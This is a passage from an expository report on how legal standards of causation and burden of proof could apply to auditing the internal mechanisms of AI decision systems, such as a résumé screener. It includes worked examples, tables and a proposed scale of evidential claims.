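Developers of general-purpose models can also sign the EU's code of practice. Its chapter on safety and security asks for rigorous evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. The chapter's examples include benchmarks, attempts to make a model fail, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. These are mostly behavioural tests. Parliament and Council note that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act.

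### American rules on reasons and disparities

US credit law is more exact than Article 86 about reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons. According to the official commentary, these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing them. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. These methods can give different reasons for the same refusal:

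| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| Payment history | 10 | 20 | 22 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in income (15 points) when she is compared with all applicants, but in payment history (12 points) when she is compared with those who just passed. The law permits either comparison, so a reason can be legally acceptable without being the only defensible one. An experimenter who replaces a component's activation with an average similarly has to choose which cases to average over.

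Federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to such reasons. An applicant who claims under Title VII that a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group must identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. But if she shows that the elements of the employer's process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. She could therefore try to avoid naming a component of the screener by arguing that the screener is a single practice or that nobody can separate its components. If the developer replied that the components can be separated, she would have good reason to demand the experiments that separate them.

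### Who has to prove causation when the developer has the evidence

A claimant normally has to prove causation, even if the other side holds the evidence. Section 28(b) of the Restatement makes a narrow exception, which dates from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In that case, two hunters negligently fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from, so California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Under section 28(b), the claimant has to sue all the wrongdoers and prove that each exposed him to a risk of harm and that at least one of them caused the harm. The burden shifts to the defendants only if the claimant cannot reasonably be expected to prove which of them caused it.

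This exception would rarely help the rejected applicant. Uncertainty about which of two components operated doesn't trigger it, because components are not defendants. It might apply if two developers' faulty screeners had both flagged her and nobody knew which flag the employer acted on. Even then, a court would have to extend a rule that the drafters wrote for physical and emotional harm.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is more relevant to a developer that failed to keep records. A father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court made the hotel disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. If a developer deletes a model version it had a duty to keep, an applicant could argue the developer should bear the resulting uncertainty.

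The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses the problem more directly. It treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will cover products that companies put on the market after that date. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier:

| Situation | Effect |
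|---|---|
| The claimant has enough evidence to make the claim plausible | The court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets |
| The defendant fails to disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The court presumes the causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes the defect, the link or both |

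The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. One example of excessive difficulty in the directive's preamble is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The developer would then bear the burden of producing a reliable account of those workings.

The directive would not compensate our applicant for a lost job. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination or purely economic loss is not enough by itself. The presumptions would matter more to a patient whom a medical chatbot had advised to take the wrong dose. Even then, a court that presumes a link between a defective product and the damage has not found that any component caused an output, so an auditor should not report the presumed link as a finding about the model.

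### Six claims from weak to strong

The scale below combines the legal tests with the experiments that could support each kind of claim. It is a proposal that no regulator has adopted, and its confidence levels are judgments rather than measured error rates.

| Claim | Legal counterpart | What to demand | Confidence an auditor could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property can be read off the activations | Relevant evidence, but only of correlation | The probe's accuracy on new examples and on randomly labelled ones | High that the information is present; none about its use |
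| Editing a component changes how often a behaviour occurs on stated inputs | General causation | The replacement value, the inputs, paired results, and controls with unrelated patches and random components | High for similar inputs, with a margin of error |
| The edit would have changed this logged decision | But-for test and specific causation | An unedited rerun that matches the record, the edited rerun, and a reason for the chosen comparison | Nearly certain with exact replay; otherwise a range |
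| The component was operating, and the auditor tested for backups | NESS test and the rules for concurrent causes | Recorded activations, restoration tests, joint removals, and tests that hold other components fixed | Moderate to high, but only for the components tested |
| This is the only mechanism | Defence that something else was the sole cause | All of the above, plus searches with several methods and checks on models with a known second mechanism | Low for a large model |
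| The model contains no mechanism of a given kind | Proof of a negative | A definition of the kind, the search's detection rate, a list of what it covered, and behavioural tests | Very low; report a limit instead |

The claims are ordered by how much each asserts, but confidence doesn't fall steadily down the list. With an exact replay, an auditor can be more certain about one logged decision than about a rate, because a rate has sampling error and may not hold for other applicants. A claim also doesn't always include the ones above it. For example, if either of two components was enough for a rejection, both were operating, but editing only one would not have changed the decision.

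Developers often label a component by what they think it represents, such as "the career-gap detector". The label is a separate claim, and testing it requires inputs that distinguish a career gap from what usually accompanies one, such as age or missing experience. An auditor may be almost certain that an edit reversed a decision but only moderately confident in the label.

For every causal claim, the developer should also disclose any failed analyses and the assumptions that Lin and Liu want researchers to state. If the filing says where in the network a behaviour arises, the auditor can apply Mahale's filability rule to check that the location doesn't depend on the analyst's settings.

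Auditors could reasonably demand the first three kinds of evidence today from any developer who relies on internal claims and has kept the necessary records. The tests for backups are worth running when an audit has to explain why a particular event happened, but they matter less if the regulator only wants to know whether disabling a component would fix a problem. A regulator should not clear a model for release because its developer claims to have found the only mechanism or to have found none.

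### Why claims of absence are the weakest

One successful experiment can support a claim that a component affects an output, but a claim that no such effect exists requires every adequate search to fail. Suppose the screener has 1,000 components and each rerun takes a tenth of a second. Testing each component alone would take less than two minutes, testing every pair about 14 hours, and testing every set of three more than six months. These estimates cover only one replacement value and one application, and they exclude testing the directions within each component.

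The claim also depends on what counts as a mechanism. "No mechanism discriminates by sex" could mean that no component responds to names, that no feature represents sex, or that nothing associated with sex, such as membership of a women's sports team, affects the score. A developer who has searched only for a gender direction has tested a much narrower claim than readers will probably infer. A penalty may also consist of hundreds of contributions, each too small for the search to report.

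Auditors can estimate how reliably a search finds mechanisms by planting some in copies of the model. The formula for a run of clean test results also applies here. If the search finds all 30 planted mechanisms, auditors can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 9.5 per cent of such mechanisms. But mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find, and this test doesn't measure how much harder.

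Very simple systems are an exception. If a scoring formula has five inputs, anyone can check that age is not one of them, although another input may still stand in for age. For a large network, a developer should replace "no mechanism" with a statement of what it tested and found, which is less reassuring but can be checked by a second auditor. For example, the developer could report that it tested every component individually and 5,000 pairs of components on 1,000 applications, and found no effect on the score larger than 0.05.

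### One filing on the résumé screener

Suppose the developer of the screener submits a filing about the applicant with the career gap. She scored +0.8, and the software rejects anyone above 0. The filing makes six statements, and the auditor tests each one:

| Statement | Auditor's result | What the audit report can state |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 represents career gaps | A probe classifies 96 per cent of new résumés correctly | The information is present in layer 20 |
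| Component k makes rejections more common | Neutralising k lowers the rejection rate from 30 to 12 per cent on 1,000 applications | The fall is 18 percentage points, give or take 2.7, for similar applicants |
| Component k caused this rejection | The rerun reproduces +0.8; k's value from a matched résumé gives −0.4 | k was a but-for cause, compared with the same résumé with two years of work in place of the gap |
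| It did so because of the gap | Changing only k's gap direction gives +0.2 | k's response to the gap raised the score but did not decide the outcome alone |
| No other component penalises gaps | Of the 100 applicants whom the software still rejects without k, 30 pass once the auditor also removes the gap direction from component j | The statement is false |
| The screener does not discriminate by sex | Changing names and pronouns alters none of 1,000 decisions | Such changes alter fewer than 0.3 per cent of decisions on similar applications, with 95 per cent confidence |

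The margin of 2.7 points comes from the paired results. Neutralising k reversed 200 rejections and caused 20 new ones, so the average change is 180/1,000 = 0.18. Its standard error is

√((0.22 − 0.18²)/1,000) ≈ 0.014,

where 0.22 is the share of applicants whose result changed in either direction. Twice the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points.

The developer's main claim would probably have been "component k rejected her because of her career gap". The third row supports the claim that component k rejected her, but the fourth does not support the claim that it did so because of the gap. A lawyer might still use the fourth row if the law only required the gap to have contributed to the rejection. A single counterexample refutes the fifth statement, and finding one is much easier than proving the statement true.

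The auditor can keep the last statement only by rewriting it as a behavioural result, and it doesn't cover proxies for sex, such as attendance at a women's college.

The applicant may not need these internal results. If the auditor runs the whole matched résumé through the screener and it passes, the employer can tell her that two years of work in place of the gap would have changed the result. She can understand and challenge that answer, and it is closer to what the Court of Justice described than any statement about component k. The internal results are more useful to the developer, who has to repair the screener, and to a regulator who wants to check that disabling k won't leave j penalising the same people.

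### Proposals for reviewing the evidence

Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform where specialists could keep reviewing claims after publication, rather than a fixed scale like the one above. If a later result refuted an assumption, the platform would lower the rating of every claim that depended on it and alert people who followed those claims. AI agents could trace these dependencies and rerun code, while humans checked their work.

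Continuous review would help auditors because an assessment can become outdated even if the model never changes. For example, a regulator who had accepted a filing based on one kind of patch would learn that researchers had since found a flaw in that kind of patch. Lan and colleagues compare their plan with GRADE, a framework that doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence. But their platform has no users yet, and they leave open who would govern and enforce the guidelines.

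Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, want companies to commit to a causal account before they use a system. A lender, for instance, would publish a diagram of how sex, age, debt and credit history influence its decisions, and mark each route as permitted or forbidden. The Causal Harm Rate is then

share of applicants whose decision changes when sex changes along the forbidden routes only.

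For each decision, the lender would also store a signed record that includes the input, the prediction and a digital fingerprint of the diagram, so that nobody could later replace the diagram with a more favorable one.

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested this on 2,000 of 10,000 invented credit applicants based on data from the Palestine Monetary Authority. The rate was 0.430 when they added direct discrimination against women and 0 when sex affected decisions only through permitted routes. Comparing approval rates could not distinguish the two cases, because it showed a gap in both.

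The result depended on the diagram. When Kareem and Çeliktaş omitted the direct route from sex to the decision, the measured rate fell from 0.430 to 0.012, although the discrimination remained. A lender could therefore file a signed, tamper-proof record of an analysis that had missed the problem. The signature shows that the lender didn't change its account afterwards, but not that the account was correct. The method traces routes from inputs to outputs in simple classifiers, so it does not support claims about components of a language model.

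Committing in advance is still worth borrowing. Before running an experiment on a disputed decision, a developer could register the component, the replacement value, the output measure and the test inputs. This would stop it from trying ten replacement values and reporting only the most flattering result. Lan and colleagues' system would then keep the claim up to date, and Mahale's rule would test whether other reasonable settings give the same statement. None of these proposals removes the need to rerun the model.

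### Cost, trade secrets and box-ticking

Developers may object that such audits cost too much. Auditing a single decision takes little computing if the developer has kept the right records, because the auditor needs only one unedited run and a few edited ones. Building matched résumés and checking the labels takes more staff time. The search for backups and rival mechanisms is the most expensive step because the number of combinations to test grows rapidly, so a regulator should reserve it for serious harms. When the AI Office finds non-compliance in a system it supervises, it can recover its costs from the company.

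Kareem and Çeliktaş present their signed records as requiring little computation to produce, but their speed figures are hard to reconcile. They report 10,000 records in 122 milliseconds on one processing thread, or about 82,000 per second, but only 4,120 per second with 32 threads in parallel. Both figures measure how fast evidence is stored and exclude the work of checking whether it is true.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection, since the weights are often a developer's most valuable property. The European Commission's rules on evaluating general-purpose models restrict who sees such secrets. Outside experts must keep information confidential and follow security protocols, and the Commission considers any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission accuses a developer of an infringement, it can show other companies' unredacted documents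 to named outside lawyers and experts without giving them to the developer's staff.

An auditor's public report can give the claim, the comparison and the scores before and after the edit without including the weights. Secrecy may justify limits on who repeats the experiment, but a developer can't fairly expect a regulator to rely on a claim about a model's internal mechanism that nobody outside the company has been able to test.

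The third worry is that developers will learn to fill in the forms without doing good work. Lan and colleagues share this worry. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements without treating a completed checklist as proof of quality, and they would let researchers remove any requirement that turned out to be arbitrary.

Regulators could also standardise the wrong thing. Mahale found that, among the choices an analyst makes directly, the measure of performance had the largest effect on the statement a provider would file. That measure explained only 0.7 per cent of the variation in circuit size, while the method of removing connections, together with the altered inputs used for comparison, explained 78.8 per cent. A regulator who saw the figures for circuit size would naturally prescribe a removal method, but providers could all follow it and still submit contradictory statements.

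Auditors can make box-ticking harder by including a test whose answer the developer doesn't know. They could secretly disable component k in some copies of the screener and ask the developer's team to repeat its analysis on every copy. If the team still names k as the cause of rejections in copies where k is disabled, then even if the paperwork is complete, the auditor should reject the analysis.
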